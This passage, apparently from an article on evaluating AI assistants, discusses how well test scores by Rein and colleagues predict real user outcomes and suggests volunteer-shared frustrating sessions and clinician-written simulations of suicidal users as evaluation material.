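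The drawback is that nobody knows how well the scores predict what happens to real users, and Rein and colleagues don't claim that they do. A company could reduce this uncertainty with volunteers who agree beforehand to share ordinary frustrating sessions, such as an afternoon spent on a persistent bug, and who can delete anything before a researcher sees it. For suicidal users, simulations written by clinicians are probably the best available material, even though the test then leaves out the people who most need the assistant to respond well.
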